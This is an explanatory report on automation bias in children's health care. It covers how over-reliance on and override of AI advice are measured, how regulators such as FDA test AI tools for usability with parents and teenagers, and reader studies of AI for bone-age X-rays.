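# Overriding and over-relying on AI in children's health care: evidence from clinicians, caregivers and adolescents

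## What do override and over-reliance mean when the patient is a child?

Artificial intelligence (AI) now gives advice at many points in a child's health care. A program marks a possible fracture on an X-ray, a hospital record system warns that a dose looks too high, a chatbot tells a parent whether a fever can wait until morning. AI advice, in this sense, is any output of a model that bears on a decision about a patient, such as a diagnosis, a risk score, a dose or a suggested action. Research on reliance studies what people do with that advice: when clinicians, caregivers and adolescents follow it, when they reject it, and how often each choice turns out to be right. (A caregiver is a parent or other adult who looks after the child and decides or acts on the child's behalf.)

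In a hypothetical case, a 14-month-old girl comes to an emergency department with a cough, and software that reads her chest X-ray flags an enlarged heart. The doctor thinks the heart looks normal for her age, and may well be right, because children have larger hearts relative to their chests than adults do. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (Erdman, Heller and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on adult chest X-rays falsely reported enlarged hearts in healthy children under 11, and did so more often the younger the child was. But a viral infection of the heart muscle can also begin with a cough and tiredness, and in that case the flag would be an early sign of a dangerous illness. The doctor risks ordering an unnecessary heart scan by following a false flag, or sending home a child with a failing heart by dismissing a true one.

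### The terms, and where they come from

An override is a decision to depart from the advice or dismiss the alert, whether or not that decision is right. It counts as appropriate when an independent review or the later outcome shows it was correct.

Over-reliance means following wrong AI advice when one's own judgement or other evidence would have given the right answer. The doctor over-relies if she drops her correct reading of a healthy heart because the software gives a different one. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice and ending with a wrong answer, as she would if she sent the infected child home. Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's advice over contrary evidence, causes over-reliance. It can lead to commission errors, which are acting on wrong advice, and omission errors, which are failing to act because the system gave no prompt.

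This vocabulary comes from aviation. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly scenarios that offered chances for both errors, and described pilots using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes a simpler experiment in which 80 undergraduates did a simulated flight task. Half of them had a monitoring aid that prompted them to respond to gauges and map positions. They knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always accurate. On six events the aid failed to prompt them, and they missed an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. On six others the aid gave a wrong instruction, and they followed it an average of 3.92 times.

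Students with the aid in that experiment still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses in 100 compared with 84 for those without it, so a tool can cause a new kind of mistake and still be worth having. They also underrated the aid, guessing that it gave correct instructions about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They over-relied on it even so, which is a good reason not to treat a questionnaire about trust as a measure of reliance.

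The same pattern appears in prescribing. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) gave 120 Australian medical students simulated cases, each including one unsafe medicine. None of the cases was designed around children. The students worked with and without clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians advice or warnings about a particular patient, using fixed rules or a learned model. They missed the unsafe medicine in 49.1% of cases without the software and in 77.8% when the software failed to warn them, though they always had access to a drug reference. False alerts led them to leave out a safe medicine in 64.3% of cases. They overrode correct alerts in only 8.3% of cases.

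A commission error means following wrong advice, so despite its name it can consist of not acting. The students made this error when they followed the false alerts and did not prescribe. If a false allergy warning leads a clinician to withhold a child's antibiotic, the harm comes from the missing treatment.

It is less clear how far this applies to diagnosis than the ready use of the term suggests. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of physicians' diagnostic work, Sánchez (2026) judges that the evidence of harm from reliance comes from single studies or studies with limited designs. In one of these, a mammography experiment, readers did worse after false AI suggestions.

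### Crossing the first answer with the advice

To score reliance, researchers need to know what the person thought before seeing the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that researchers disagree about whether to take that first answer into account. Ten studies used what the review calls the traditional view, which counts any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person had already made the same mistake alone. Another ten used a scheme introduced by Schemmer and colleagues in 2023, which starts from the person's first answer. "Over-reliance" can therefore be counted differently in different papers.

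With a first answer on record, every case falls into one of four rows.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Mistake corrected | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Appropriate override | Over-reliance |
| Right | Right | Agreement, which reveals nothing about reliance | Under-reliance, after an odd change of mind |
| Wrong | Wrong | Appropriate override, after a change of mind | Shared mistake; over-reliance only if other evidence pointed to the right answer |

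The two useful rates come from the top two rows. Among cases where the person began wrong and the advice was right, how many mistakes did the person correct? Schemmer and colleagues' name for that share is relative AI reliance:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{mistakes corrected}}{\text{mistakes corrected} + \text{mistakes kept}}$$

Among cases where the person began right and the advice was wrong, the matching share is relative self-reliance:

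$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right answers kept}}{\text{right answers kept} + \text{right answers given up}}$$

Neither rate means much alone, because only a doctor who can tell good advice from bad scores well on both. A doctor who always follows the software scores 100% on the first rate (following correct advice) and 0% on the second (rejecting wrong advice), and a doctor who always ignores it scores the reverse.

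The bottom two rows are excluded because a person who already agreed with the software may not have considered its advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) restricts its measures to cases of initial disagreement for this reason. *Explain To Decide* (2023) likewise criticizes the common shortcut of reporting the percentage of right advice that people followed and of wrong advice that they ignored. Those percentages mix discernment with overlap between people's own answers and the software's.

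### Why agreement and override rates are not enough

As an invented example, suppose two doctors each judge 100 children's X-rays on one yes-or-no question. The software is right on 80 films and wrong on 20. Before seeing its advice, each doctor is right on 60 of the 80 films the software gets right and 15 of the 20 it gets wrong, for a total of 75.

| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that match the advice | 83 | 83 |
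| Overrides | 17 | 17 |
| Mistakes corrected after right advice | 15 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Right answers kept after wrong advice | 12 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Final answers that are right | 87 | 69 |

Doctors A and B have the same agreement rate and the same override rate. They also have the same "switch fraction", another common measure, because each switched to the software's answer in 18 of 35 disagreements. Yet using the software raised Doctor A's number of right answers from 75 to 87 and lowered Doctor B's from 75 to 69.

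A hospital that logs alerts and dismissals has only the second line of that table. Reviewers can recover part of the rest by judging which overrides were appropriate (12 of 17 for Doctor A, 3 of 17 for Doctor B). The hospital still has no record of what each doctor thought beforehand. The log also has no entry for a warning that should have appeared but didn't, so it misses omission errors.

Doses need a slightly different measure, because a person can move part of the way towards the AI's answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the "weight of advice", the degree to which a person shifts a first answer towards the AI's. A father who had 4 ml in mind, reads the AI's answer of 6 ml on his phone and gives 5 ml has moved half the distance, a weight of 0.5. Like the agreement rate, this measure doesn't account for whether the AI was right,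 so the weight is 0.5 whether 6 ml was the correct dose or a dangerous one.

The two reliance rates also have drawbacks. Calculating them requires a reference answer, which for a sick child may arrive weeks later or never. They also rest on few cases when both the clinician and the software are usually right. If a clinician is right 90% of the time, the software is right 95% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, then only about 45 of 1,000 cases will pair a correct clinician with wrong advice. In the usual method, followed by 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, people commit to an answer before seeing the advice, which probably makes them more careful than they would be on a busy shift. Twenty of the 22 studies also recruited novices rather than experts, so there is little experience of using these rates with clinicians, and less in paediatrics.

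### What is different about children

The best-documented difference is that much of the software was made for adults. In Boston Children's Hospital's *AI-enabled medical devices are burgeoning, but many haven’t been tested in children*, Ryan Brewster's team reports on 876 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised. Only 17% had labels that explicitly covered children, 33% were for adults only, and the documents for the other 50% did not mention paediatric use. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, a later and stricter count, found that 42 devices, or 4.4%, had labels for patients aged 0 to 17, including five exclusively for children. It separately counted another 74 devices whose labels covered young adults aged 18 and over, which may explain part of the gap.

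Clinicians who treat children have long used adult devices off-label (outside their authorised use), often because there was nothing else. AI tools developed for adults can perform poorly in children. Baylor College of Medicine's *Beyond the Label* (2026) cites an adult-developed algorithm for thyroid nodules (lumps in a gland in the neck) whose specificity in children was 36%, meaning it raised a false alarm on nearly two-thirds of the harmless ones. That figure doesn't show how clinicians respond to such alarms, but reasoning suggests two opposite possibilities. A doctor in a general hospital who has seen a tool work well on adults may trust it just as much with the occasional child. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warned in 2019 that a usually reliable model may go on making confident predictions for an unfamiliar kind of patient, and that a busy clinician may not question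 them. A doctor in a children's hospital, who sees the false alarms daily, may instead start ignoring the tool's alarms, including the correct ones.

Much of this stems from a shortage of training data from children. *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (Cincinnati Children's, 2026) reports that researchers found only 6,026 images of children among 512,608 public medical images with age information. Adult X-rays outnumbered children's by 128 to 1 and adult CT scans by 317 to 1, though for ultrasound the ratio was only 6 to 1. A paediatric label doesn't guarantee that a tool is reliable, since models made for children often learn from small or unusual groups. *Explainable AI*, a 2025 review, cites systematic reviews that rated up to 77% of paediatric models at high risk of bias. A clinician who checks a tool's output less carefully because it is "for children" may be relying on a model trained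 mostly on complicated cases from a few specialist hospitals.

Children's growth makes AI advice harder to check. A heart rate of 140 is normal in a baby but alarming in a resting teenager. A growing bone has a plate of cartilage near its end that shows on an X-ray as a dark line, which an untrained person or a model trained on adult bones can mistake for a break. Erdman and colleagues measured how one such change, in heart size, affects software, but not how it affects the people using it. The effect on people is an inference: a clinician who knows the norms for each age has grounds to override the AI, while one who seldom sees children has no firm initial judgment and will probably defer to it. Raees and Papangelis do report that people rely on AI more when they lack expertise, especially on complex tasks, but the studies they reviewed mostly tested lay users.

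Weight-based dosing can encourage both over-reliance and override. At 15 mg of paracetamol per kilogram, a 10 kg child needs 150 mg. If somebody enters the child's weight in pounds, 22, into a box meant for kilograms, the software multiplies correctly and recommends 330 mg. On an adult ward, a dose twice the usual size tends to look odd. In a children's hospital, patients range from 3 kg newborns to 60 kg teenagers, so few doses look odd by themselves. People also like to delegate arithmetic, which makes them more likely to accept the software's answer. But rules that flag ordinary weight-based doses can encourage override by causing alert fatigue, a reduced response to warnings after many that were irrelevant or wrong.

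Childhood cancers make up about 1% of new cancer diagnoses, according to two radiologists quoted in the Radiology Business article *5 barriers to AI adoption in pediatric cancer imaging*, and individual tumour types are rarer still. This rarity leaves models with few examples to learn from, and it also distorts what people learn from using them. If a disease affects 10 children in 10,000, a tool that catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy children will raise 9 true flags and about 500 false ones. A clinician who dismisses every flag will have an override rate that looks alarmingly high, yet about 98% of those overrides will be appropriate. The habit is still a bad one, because the clinician will miss all nine sick children the tool found. Rarity can also lead to over-reliance, because a clinician who has never seen the disease has little basis for questioning a confident false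 diagnosis.

Finally, the decision rarely belongs to one person. A toddler cannot describe chest pain, so the clinician has to rely on a caregiver's account, which may be the best evidence against the software's advice. An older child may have her own opinions and be able to look things up on a phone. Each of them can arrive with a different first answer, and the caregiver's may have come from a chatbot. Involving more people may make it more likely that someone catches an error, but each person may also assume that somebody else has checked. The two reliance rates capture neither effect, because they measure one person's decisions at a time. For example, a doctor can correctly override a wrong dose in the clinic, and a parent can then go home, ask the chatbot again and give the wrong dose. A study that recorded only the doctor's final answer would count that as an appropriate override.

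## How are usability and comprehension tested with clinicians, caregivers and adolescents?

Reliance rates depend in large part on choices a manufacturer makes while designing a tool, such as which questions an app asks, where the answer appears and how it is worded. Human factors engineering, also called usability engineering, studies these choices. Its main reference in the United States is FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), which covers devices of every kind, from glucose meters to dialysis machines, and has no special focus on AI or children.

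Suppose a company is building an app for families with a sick child at home. The user enters the child's symptoms, age and weight, and a model recommends going to an emergency department now, seeing a doctor within a day, or looking after the child at home. The app also calculates a dose of paracetamol. The company expects parents to use it, and teenagers aged 14 and over to use it by themselves.

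Most of the trouble in testing will come from the case of a 14-year-old boy who wakes at night with pain low in his belly. He has a twisted testicle, which has lost its blood supply and needs surgery within hours, but he would rather not discuss it with his mother.

### From users to critical tasks

The process begins with a description of the users, where they will use the product, and every part of it they will see, hear or touch. FDA also counts parents who supervise a child's use of a device as users. For the app, the company would describe a tired parent holding a phone in one hand in a dim bedroom, perhaps reading in a second language. It would also describe a teenager who uses a phone easily but knows little about which symptoms matter.

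Next, analysts break the use of the product into tasks and ask what could go wrong at each one. FDA gives the example of a glucose meter, which takes seven steps to use. The last three are reading the value, interpreting it and deciding what to do. With AI advice, much of the danger lies in those three steps. A first list for the app might look like this.

| Task | Use error | Possible harm | Critical? |
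|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the child's weight | Types pounds into a box meant for kilograms | Dose about 2.2 times too high | Yes |
| Report where it hurts | Taps "tummy" and leaves out the groin | App recommends home care for a twisted testicle | Yes |
| Read the recommendation | Takes "see a doctor within a day" to mean "if he's no better tomorrow" | Late treatment | Yes |
| Watch the child afterwards | Treats "care at home" as final | Nobody notices that he is getting worse | Yes |
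| Save a copy of the result | Can't find the button | Annoyance | No |

A critical task is a step that could cause serious harm if someone does it wrongly or skips it, where harm includes compromised medical care. FDA tells manufacturers to choose critical tasks by how severe the harm could be, because the probability of a use error is very hard to know before anyone has watched people use the product. A task is therefore critical if a mistake could lead to the loss of a testicle, even if only a few boys would make that mistake.

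The weight error in the first row is one of FDA's hypothetical examples, in which American users enter pounds because nothing on the device indicates that it accepts only kilograms. FDA prefers to prevent the error by changing the design. The app could show both units at once, or prompt the user to check a weight that makes no sense for the child's age. FDA's least preferred remedy is a warning in the instructions, because people forget warnings and may not have the instructions with them.

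Analysts also search complaint files and incident databases for problems with similar products. FDA notes that use errors still often surprise the analysts, which is why testing includes real users.

### Formative tests

A formative usability test is done during design to find problems to fix. It can use a rough prototype and a small sample. Undated slides from the National Academies' Board on Human-Systems Integration give a sample size of 5 to 8 people per user group.

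The typical method is think-aloud, in which participants say what they are thinking as they use a prototype. A boy might mutter, "Lower than that really, but there isn't a button for it, so tummy." The designers would learn that he chose the wrong body part because the right one was missing, a problem that analysts would not have listed without hearing him. They could then add an outline of the body that he can tap without having to type or say the word.

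FDA does not accept think-aloud in the final test because it doesn't reflect how people use a device. This is probably a bigger problem when testing AI advice, because asking a mother to explain aloud why she is accepting a recommendation gives her a reason to question it. The method could therefore make over-reliance look rarer than it is.

Company employees may take part in formative tests, but FDA warns that their familiarity with the product or reluctance to criticise it can make the results misleading. The same caution should apply to employees' teenage children, who are a convenient but poor sample.

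Emergo by UL (2023), a consultancy that runs usability tests, describes formative testing as strongly encouraged but not officially required, and adds that devices rarely pass the final test without it. The consultancy has a commercial interest in that claim, but the reasoning is sound. If real users first try the product in the final test, that test will uncover flaws that formative testing should have found, and the company will have to fix them and test again.

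### The summative test

A summative usability test checks whether the intended users can use the finished product safely. The FDA prefers the name "human factors validation testing" because some definitions of a summative test leave out parts the agency considers essential. The test must include every critical task and use the final design, realistic conditions and participants who represent the real users. If parents would get no training before downloading an app, the participants get none either.

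In our example, the tester might dim the lights, play a recording of a crying toddler and hand the mother a card that reads, "It is two in the morning. Your son has a stomach ache and has been sick once. Use the app and do what you would do at home." The tester then watches silently and records failures on critical tasks and "close calls", such as when a mother types the weight in pounds, notices and corrects it. Afterwards, the tester interviews the mother and asks about every error.

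Testers observe participants before interviewing them because, as FDA points out, a participant can make several errors without noticing any of them and have no complaints. More often, a participant completes every critical task and then describes a screen that nearly led them to make a mistake.

The summative test has no pass mark. According to the National Academies slides, FDA does not accept targets such as "90% of first-time users will program the pump in under five minutes", because manufacturers had been reporting that they beat the target without explaining the failures they saw. The company has to trace each serious failure to its cause and either change the design or show that no practical change would help and that the product's benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

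In one of FDA's hypothetical cases, three participants start flushing an infusion line while it is still attached to the patient. Interviews show that the on-screen options confused them and two other participants, who avoided the error. The company redesigns the screen and tests it again, and nobody makes the error. Promising better instructions or extra training would not have been enough without new test data.

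### Why 15 people?

FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct user group, and it counts adults and paediatric users as separate groups. The app should therefore be tested with at least 15 parents and 15 teenagers, plus 15 nurses if nurses on a telephone line will read its reports.

The usual way to explain what 15 people can reveal starts from the share of users, *p*, who would make a particular error. Each participant avoids it with probability 1 − *p*. If they behave independently, all *n* of them avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

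$$P(\text{seen at least once}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

| Share of users who make the error | Chance of seeing it among 15 people | People needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 29 |
| 5% | 54% | 59 |
| 1% | 14% | 299 |

A summative test will usually expose a common mistake, has about an even chance of catching an error that one user in 20 makes, and will probably miss a rare one. Pooling user groups lowers the chance of catching errors specific to one group. If the company recruited 12 parents and 3 teenagers, an error that 10% of teenagers make would have only a 27% chance of appearing.

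The formula can also be used to interpret a test in which nobody fails. If the true failure rate were 18%, all 15 teenagers in a test would still perform the task correctly about one time in 20. A test with no failures is therefore fairly good evidence that most people can use the design correctly, but weak evidence that failure is rare.

FDA bases the number on a 2003 experiment by Laura Faulkner, not on this formula. It objects to the formula because the chance of meeting a problem is neither known in advance nor the same for everyone, and because one problem can lead to another. Faulkner had 60 people with varying computer experience use one piece of software, then drew smaller samples from them. Samples of 15 found 97% of the known problems on average and never fewer than 90%. Samples of five averaged 86%, but one found only 55%. These figures come from general software testing, so they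 don't show how many 14-year-olds are needed to find the flaws in a triage app. FDA allows that some devices need more than 15 people per group.

### Did they understand the advice?

Testers can't observe some critical knowledge in what participants do during a one-hour session. The mother in the test may correctly choose home care without knowing which change in her son means she should take him to hospital. For such points, FDA recommends open-ended, neutral knowledge questions. A tester could ask "What, if anything, would make you change the plan tonight?" rather than "You'd go in if he got worse, wouldn't you?", which suggests the answer.

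In teach-back, a method that clinicians also use with patients, the user explains the message in their own words. The tester might say, "Imagine his father rings. What would you tell him the app recommended?" The tester then compares the reply with a prepared list of points, such as where to go, by when, and what would change the plan. If a parent misses a point, the tester treats it as a problem with the app's wording, not with the parent. Teach-back is good at revealing when users have confidently misunderstood a message, which asking "Did you understand that?" almost never does.

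However, people may understand a warning and still not follow it. In another of FDA's hypothetical examples, several people testing a glucose meter skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger, even though they have read the warning and know about the risk of infection. They explain that "that's just not how I do it".

Readability scores are cheaper, because they need no participants. The Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the American school grade needed to read a text:

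$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

The readability formula counts syllables and sentence lengths, so it can flag text that is too hard but cannot show that anyone has understood it or that the advice is right. "Seek emergency evaluation if respiratory distress develops" has 7 words and 21 syllables, which gives a grade level of 22.5. "Go to the hospital now if it gets hard to breathe" scores 2.6 and is plainly better for a frightened parent. "Stay at home now if it gets hard to breathe" scores even lower, at 0.1, but following that advice could kill a child.

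The System Usability Scale, which John Brooke devised in 1986, measures how usable people feel a product to be. They rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable and the even-numbered ones unfavourable, so the scoring reverses half of them:

$$\text{SUS} = 2.5 \times \left[\sum_{\text{odd}}(\text{rating}-1) + \sum_{\text{even}}(5-\text{rating})\right]$$

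If a mother rates the odd-numbered statements on the System Usability Scale 5, 4, 5, 4 and 5, the app gets 18 points. Ratings of 1, 2, 1, 2 and 2 on the even-numbered statements add 17. Multiplying the total of 35 by 2.5 gives a score of 87.5 out of 100. People usually compare this score, which is not a percentage, with an average of about 68 for products in general.

A mother may give a tool an excellent usability score of 87.5 just after putting a boy with a twisted testicle back to bed instead of seeking emergency care. The scale is useful for comparing two versions of a screen, but it is weak evidence of safety because, like the students' ratings of the aid in Skitka's flight experiment, it doesn't measure whether users made the right decision.

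### What changes when the user is 14

If a product's intended users include children, FDA expects the summative test to include a representative group of them. Deciding how finely to divide that group by age is harder. FDA's usual adolescent band for medical devices runs from 12 to 21, so it groups 12-year-olds with adults. A company could reasonably test 14- to 15-year-olds separately from 16- to 17-year-olds if formative tests showed that the two groups made different mistakes. Each split adds another 15 people to recruit, which gives companies a financial reason not to look closely for such differences.

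Taking part also requires a parent's permission and the child's assent. American research rules define assent as active agreement, so silence or simply going along with a parent's decision doesn't count. An ethics board decides what each study needs. Assent also affects the quality of the data, because a child who doesn't want to take part may tap whatever ends the session soonest.

The company also has to decide whether a parent should be present during testing. Our boy taps "tummy" when his mother is beside him, but he may tap the right place on the body outline when he is alone. FDA allows a manufacturer to set aside an error as a "test artefact" if unrealistic conditions caused it, but both of these conditions are realistic because both happen at home. It is sensible to test teenagers both alone and with a parent, and to interview them alone afterwards. Pairs need their own scoring rule,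 because if the mother reads out the questions and the son answers without mentioning his groin, it isn't obvious which of them failed the task.

Reading level matters for the test materials as well as the product. The original System Usability Scale includes the word "cumbersome", which some 14-year-olds won't know. A teenager who guesses its meaning adds noise to the score, and one who asks the tester gets a hint about what the tester thinks.

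The wish to please the tester affects adults too, but a teenager facing an unfamiliar adult is likely to treat the session as an exam. Testers can explain that they are testing the app, not the teenager, keep questions neutral and accept every answer without judgement, as FDA advises for all participants. If the app gives advice, a teenager who thinks the tester built it has a social reason to follow that advice, so the test may overstate how much he would rely on it at home. A teenager who suspects a trick may question everything, in which case the test will understate his reliance.

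Any test that shows teenagers deliberately wrong health advice also needs a careful debriefing, because a 14-year-old may otherwise go home believing that groin pain can wait until morning.

### What regulators ask for

FDA's 2016 guidance, which is not legally binding, is still the reference for how to run the process. A second guidance document, on how much of the evidence a company must send to the agency, became final on 29 May 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026). FDA began applying it on 1 August 2026.

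In a town hall for industry, FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), staff explained the three submission categories:

- **Category 1** covers a change that does not affect how people use an existing device. The company sends a conclusion and a short summary.
- **Category 2** covers products with no critical tasks, changes that leave the critical tasks alone, and some simple or familiar designs. The company sends a reasoned argument for not submitting a new summative test.
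- **Category 3** calls for a full report, including the summative test.

A new triage app with several critical tasks and no similar earlier product from the same company would probably be in Category 3. Andrea Fiala of FDA's human factors team stressed that the category determines what a company submits, not what testing it should do.

A separate guidance document, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), covers whether the app counts as a medical device. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued three weeks earlier, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, so the triage app is one, though FDA has chosen not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk software. The definition depends on what the maker intends the software to do, so a general chatbot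 that a father asks about a fever may not count as a device and may not be subject to this system of testing.

Software for clinicians can fall outside the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information, must support a professional's judgement without replacing it, and must let the professional review the basis for each recommendation. A program that marks fractures on children's X-rays is still a device because it analyses medical images.

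FDA recommends that developers meet the last criterion by describing the software's underlying data in plain language, so that clinicians can judge whether the data represent their patients. A paediatrician could then see, for example, that a model was trained on data from adults. FDA also recommends that developers report groups in which performance is untested or highly variable, and flag missing or unexpected inputs for the individual patient. It does not think that software for urgent decisions can meet this criterion, because clinicians would not have time to review this information. The law firm AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* reports that FDA also warns in the guidance about automation bias, especially under time pressure.

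Outside the United States, the common reference is IEC 62366-1, a usability engineering standard published in 2015 and amended in 2020. Emergo by UL describes it as a general blueprint that European and British regulators widely accept, and the Johner Institute lists it among the standards that FDA recognises. FDA also drew on it for several definitions in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2022), the draft that preceded this year's guidance. The standard covers much the same steps as FDA's guidance, from identifying users and hazards to formative and summative evaluation, but it does not require a minimum of 15 people.

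Article 14 of the EU AI Act explicitly addresses over-reliance. Providers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. The article does not prescribe a test of whether people actually do these things. It also concerns people assigned to oversee a system, so it fits a radiologist at work better than a mother using one at home.

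These duties do not apply yet. An amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, as medical devices usually are.

### Can a product pass without anyone meeting a wrong answer?

Critics of this system argue that if a summative test includes only cases where the app is right, the company learns nothing about what happens when the app is wrong, even if every participant uses it perfectly.

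Suppose the boy reports everything, groin included, and the model still recommends home care. His mother understands the recommendation and puts him back to bed. FDA defines a use error as an action that differs from what the manufacturer expected and leads to a result the user did not expect. The device's failure must not be the sole cause, and the result must be at least potentially harmful. The mother did what the manufacturer expected, so on a strict reading she made no use error, and the company should address the model's mistake through accuracy testing. But accuracy testing evaluates the model without the mother, so usability testing and accuracy testing can both miss her over-reliance.

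The word "solely" in FDA's guidance leaves room for a better reading. If the boy was pale, vomiting and unable to walk, his mother had evidence against the advice, so the model's mistake was not the only cause of the harm. FDA also recognises hazards that combine use with device failure, and it wants tests to include rare but dangerous situations. One of its hypothetical examples is a failure of reliance, in which a user ignores a genuine overheating warning because the device has given so many false alarms.

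A careful manufacturer can therefore list "notice when the advice doesn't fit the child, and get help" as a critical task. The summative test must then include wrong advice, because participants can't perform the task without it. This is practical, since researchers have already planted wrong advice in simulated paediatric trauma cases. The current process allows such a test, but the criticism is right that a product can pass without one, because the manufacturer decides whether to include it based on its own risk analysis.

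Testers are much more likely to observe over-reliance if they plant an error in the app's advice. If the app is wrong in 5% of cases and half of parents would follow its wrong advice, a test in which 15 parents each bring one ordinary case has about a 32% chance of catching even one parent doing so. If every parent receives one wrong recommendation, the chance is above 99.9%. But 15 parents are too few to measure how often over-reliance happens. If 7 of them followed the wrong advice, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 73%. Testers can use a summative test to find out whether over-reliance happens and why, but they need a larger research experiment to estimate its rate.

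Software updates create a second gap. One example in FDA's town hall is a program that detects lesions in the gut. If the manufacturer improves the algorithm without changing the interface, the update is a Category 1 change and needs only a short summary. That seems reasonable for the buttons and menus, but people learn when to distrust a tool from the mistakes it makes. If a new version of a fracture detector stopped missing one type of break in toddlers and began missing another, clinicians could keep double-checking the wrong films. The fracture example is an inference from an adult product. As Fiala noted, a manufacturer may still need to test even when it doesn't need to submit.

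Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. Manufacturers send FDA a summative report when the category calls for one and keep the remaining records themselves. A children's hospital choosing a product may have to ask the company how many adolescents took part, which critical tasks they failed, and whether any of them saw a wrong recommendation.

In *Research Trends in Artificial Intelligence Applications in Human Factors Health Care*, Asan and Choudhury (2021) reviewed 48 studies from human factors journals and conferences and concluded that researchers had made little effort to test health AI under realistic conditions with a user-centred approach. About 26 of the studies relied on surveys and interviews. In one, 51 patients with multiple sclerosis, 6 neurologists and 6 nurses found an assessment tool simple and said they would use it again. Another involved two physical therapists and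 tested a wearable sensor for people recovering from knee injuries, which mistook 3 of 18 other movements for leg lifts. These are adult conditions, and the review stops at 2020, before parents had chatbots to consult, so it is useful mainly as a reminder that a favourable usability study may have recorded only opinions.

### Are trust and reliance the right things to measure?

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that researchers judge AI for clinicians too narrowly, by trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task, and that a tool can score well on these measures without benefiting patients. This criticism applies to tests that include wrong advice, because those tests measure reliance. Their position paper draws partly on their own work in adult intensive care and presents no new experiment.

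Part of their argument is that reliance can be partial. Clinicians often accept one piece of a recommendation and leave the rest, or let it change how urgently they act. The doctor in the previous section who sees a false flag for an enlarged heart might keep her own diagnosis but ask the family to come back in two days. A scoring sheet with only "followed" and "overrode" boxes can't record that combination.

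A return visit prompted by wrong AI advice could still help the child if the doctor catches a different problem early. Sivaraman and colleagues make this point about experiments in which incorrect AI diagnoses "mislead" clinicians. In practice, a doubtful suggestion may lead to a useful test or follow-up, but an experiment that ends with the diagnosis doesn't measure that benefit. They also object to the usual design, in which clinicians give an answer, see the AI's advice and then give a final answer, because a hospital may deliver the same advice as a bedside alert or after the doctor has placed the order. AI can also help without affecting the decision, for example when a doctor uses its explanation to show a family why a scan is needed.

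This is a strong argument against treating a reliance score as a measure of clinical benefit, but a weaker one against measuring reliance at all. The paper favours keeping these measures and using them in more realistic tasks, such as having radiologists write a free-text report as they would for a real patient. It also accepts that calibrating people's reliance is essential when an unpredictable system performs a task on which lives depend.

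Children's care adds a practical reason to keep the measures, because serious harms are rare. Outcomes are the better test of benefit, but a trial might need thousands of families to detect a difference in serious harms, and it might still include no child with a twisted testicle. A test that gives a few dozen parents deliberately wrong advice can show that the app's wording persuades people to ignore a child in obvious pain. The company can then fix the wording before release. It would still have to test with real families whether the app gets sick children to hospital sooner than a telephone call to a nurse does.

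## Does AI advice help or mislead clinicians who read children's X-rays?

On average, AI advice helps clinicians who read children's X-rays, usually by a small margin. Most of the evidence comes from reader studies, in which clinicians interpret the same images with and without AI advice and researchers score their readings against a reference answer. Studies of bone age and fractures have used children's X-rays. The experiments with deliberately false advice have used adult mammograms and brain scans, so applying their results to children is an extrapolation.

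### Bone age in six hospitals

Bone age is an estimate of how far a child's skeleton has matured. Doctors use it to investigate growth disorders, predict adult height and plan treatment for a curved spine. A radiologist matches an X-ray of the left hand and wrist to the closest image in an atlas of standard images. If an eight-year-old girl's hand looks like the atlas image for age six, her bone age is six.

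The task is tedious, and radiologists often disagree about the answer. The task suits research on reliance because the answer is a single number, so researchers can measure how far each reader's answer is from the experts' estimate. They usually report the average size of that gap, regardless of whether the reader's answer was too high or too low.

David Eng of Stanford University led a randomised trial of this task at six American centres, published in 2021. According to Syfrah (2018), a website that republishes trial registry entries, the investigators assigned each hand X-ray at random to a reading with or without AI. The radiologists knew which number came from the algorithm and had the final say. In all, 93 radiologists read 792 X-rays with AI and 739 without. Ridley (2021), in *AI aids assessment of skeletal age on radiographs*, gives the results:

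| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 5.95 months | 5.36 months |
| Readings off by more than 1 year | 13% | 9.3% |
| Readings off by more than 2 years | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Median reading time | 142 seconds | 102 seconds |

David Rubin, a radiologist at New York University, wrote in an accompanying editorial that the gain in accuracy was small and unlikely to matter clinically. That is fair for the average gain, which was less than three weeks. The drop in large errors looks more useful, because an error of more than two years could plausibly change a child's treatment. Readings with errors that large fell from about 13 to about 4.

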